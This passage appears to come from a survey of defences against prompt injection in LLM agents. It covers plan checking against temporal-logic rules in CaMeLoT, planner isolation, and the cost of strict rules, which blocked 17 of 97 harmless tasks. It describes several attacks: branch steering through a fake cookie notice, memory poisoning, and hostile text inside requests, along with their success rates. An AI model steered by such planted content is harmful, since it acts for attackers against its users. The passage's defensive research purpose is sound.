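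A developer can also check the finished plan before the agent acts. *PlanFlip* tested checks that relied on a model's opinion or on comparison with a second plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, describes checking the plan against fixed security rules instead. Nikolaou and colleagues built such a check into CaMeLoT. It converts CaMeL's program into a map of every path a run could take, and a standard verification tool tests the map against rules such as:

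AG(isolate a host ⇒ approval requested earlier)

AF(isolate a host)

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". The first rule forbids cutting a computer off from the network without first requesting approval. The second requires the agent to cut it off at some point, so it catches plans that omit this step. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path, which the planner can use to repair the plan. This happens before the agent runs any tools, so no actions need to be undone.

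The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, each breaking one of seven rules. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this because they chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT also caught four unsafe plans that a model wrote in response to careless requests, such as one that told it to skip the approval. A plan check can therefore catch some bad requests, which control-flow integrity alone can't do.

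In a comparison on AgentDojo that included no attacks, CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. The other six depend on facts that become known only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file.

### Work that depends on what the agent reads

All these designs have trouble when the user can't say in advance what the agent should do. Ma and colleagues give the example of a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The actions depend on the list, so the planner must either read it or leave the job undone. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases where outside content determined the action, compared with 43.3 and 63.9 percent for the two more precise kinds of request. Three defences that restrict the agent's actions or data kept the rate at 11 percent or below for every kind of request. Two of them did so partly by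 allowing the agent only to read on many of the open-ended tasks, which is safe but prevents it from completing a to-do list.

A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing branches into its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The paper's headline claim is that the agent retains up to 57 percent of a frontier model's performance, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt the rate was 28 percent, which is closer to what a user would get, because a user can't repeat an action such as sending an email and keep only the best result. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

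If a plan has branches, false data can also influence which steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a routine step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site while following its plan exactly. They call this branch steering, and neither of the two extra checks they tried stopped every version of the attack.

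The disguised flood would work in much the same way. Suppose the network agent's fixed plan is to limit traffic if the pattern looks like an attack and otherwise to log it. If the quarantined model mistakes the flood for load balancing, the agent only logs the traffic. A CaMeLoT rule that required the agent to limit traffic on every path would also limit it when there was no attack, and a rule that applied only after the agent had detected an attack would not apply here because it had detected none.

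Isolating the planner doesn't help when the hostile text is in the request itself. GTG-1002's operators wrote the requests themselves, and a user can paste in a hostile passage without noticing. Memory can also undo the isolation. If the planner reads saved notes along with the request, and one of them came from a poisoned document, the planner is again computing P(g, x ⊕ ε, r). To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the origin tags on every stored note and hide the untrusted notes from the planner, which would make memory much less useful for planning.

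Strict rules also block legitimate work. CaMeL and CaMeLoT both rejected 17 of the 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks. A company can let a person approve blocked tasks, but that brings back the approval fatigue that Willison worried about. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, an agent that tries to plan within the rules so that it needs to ask for approval less often. For Bob's document, such an agent might look up his address in the company directory instead of taking it from the notes.
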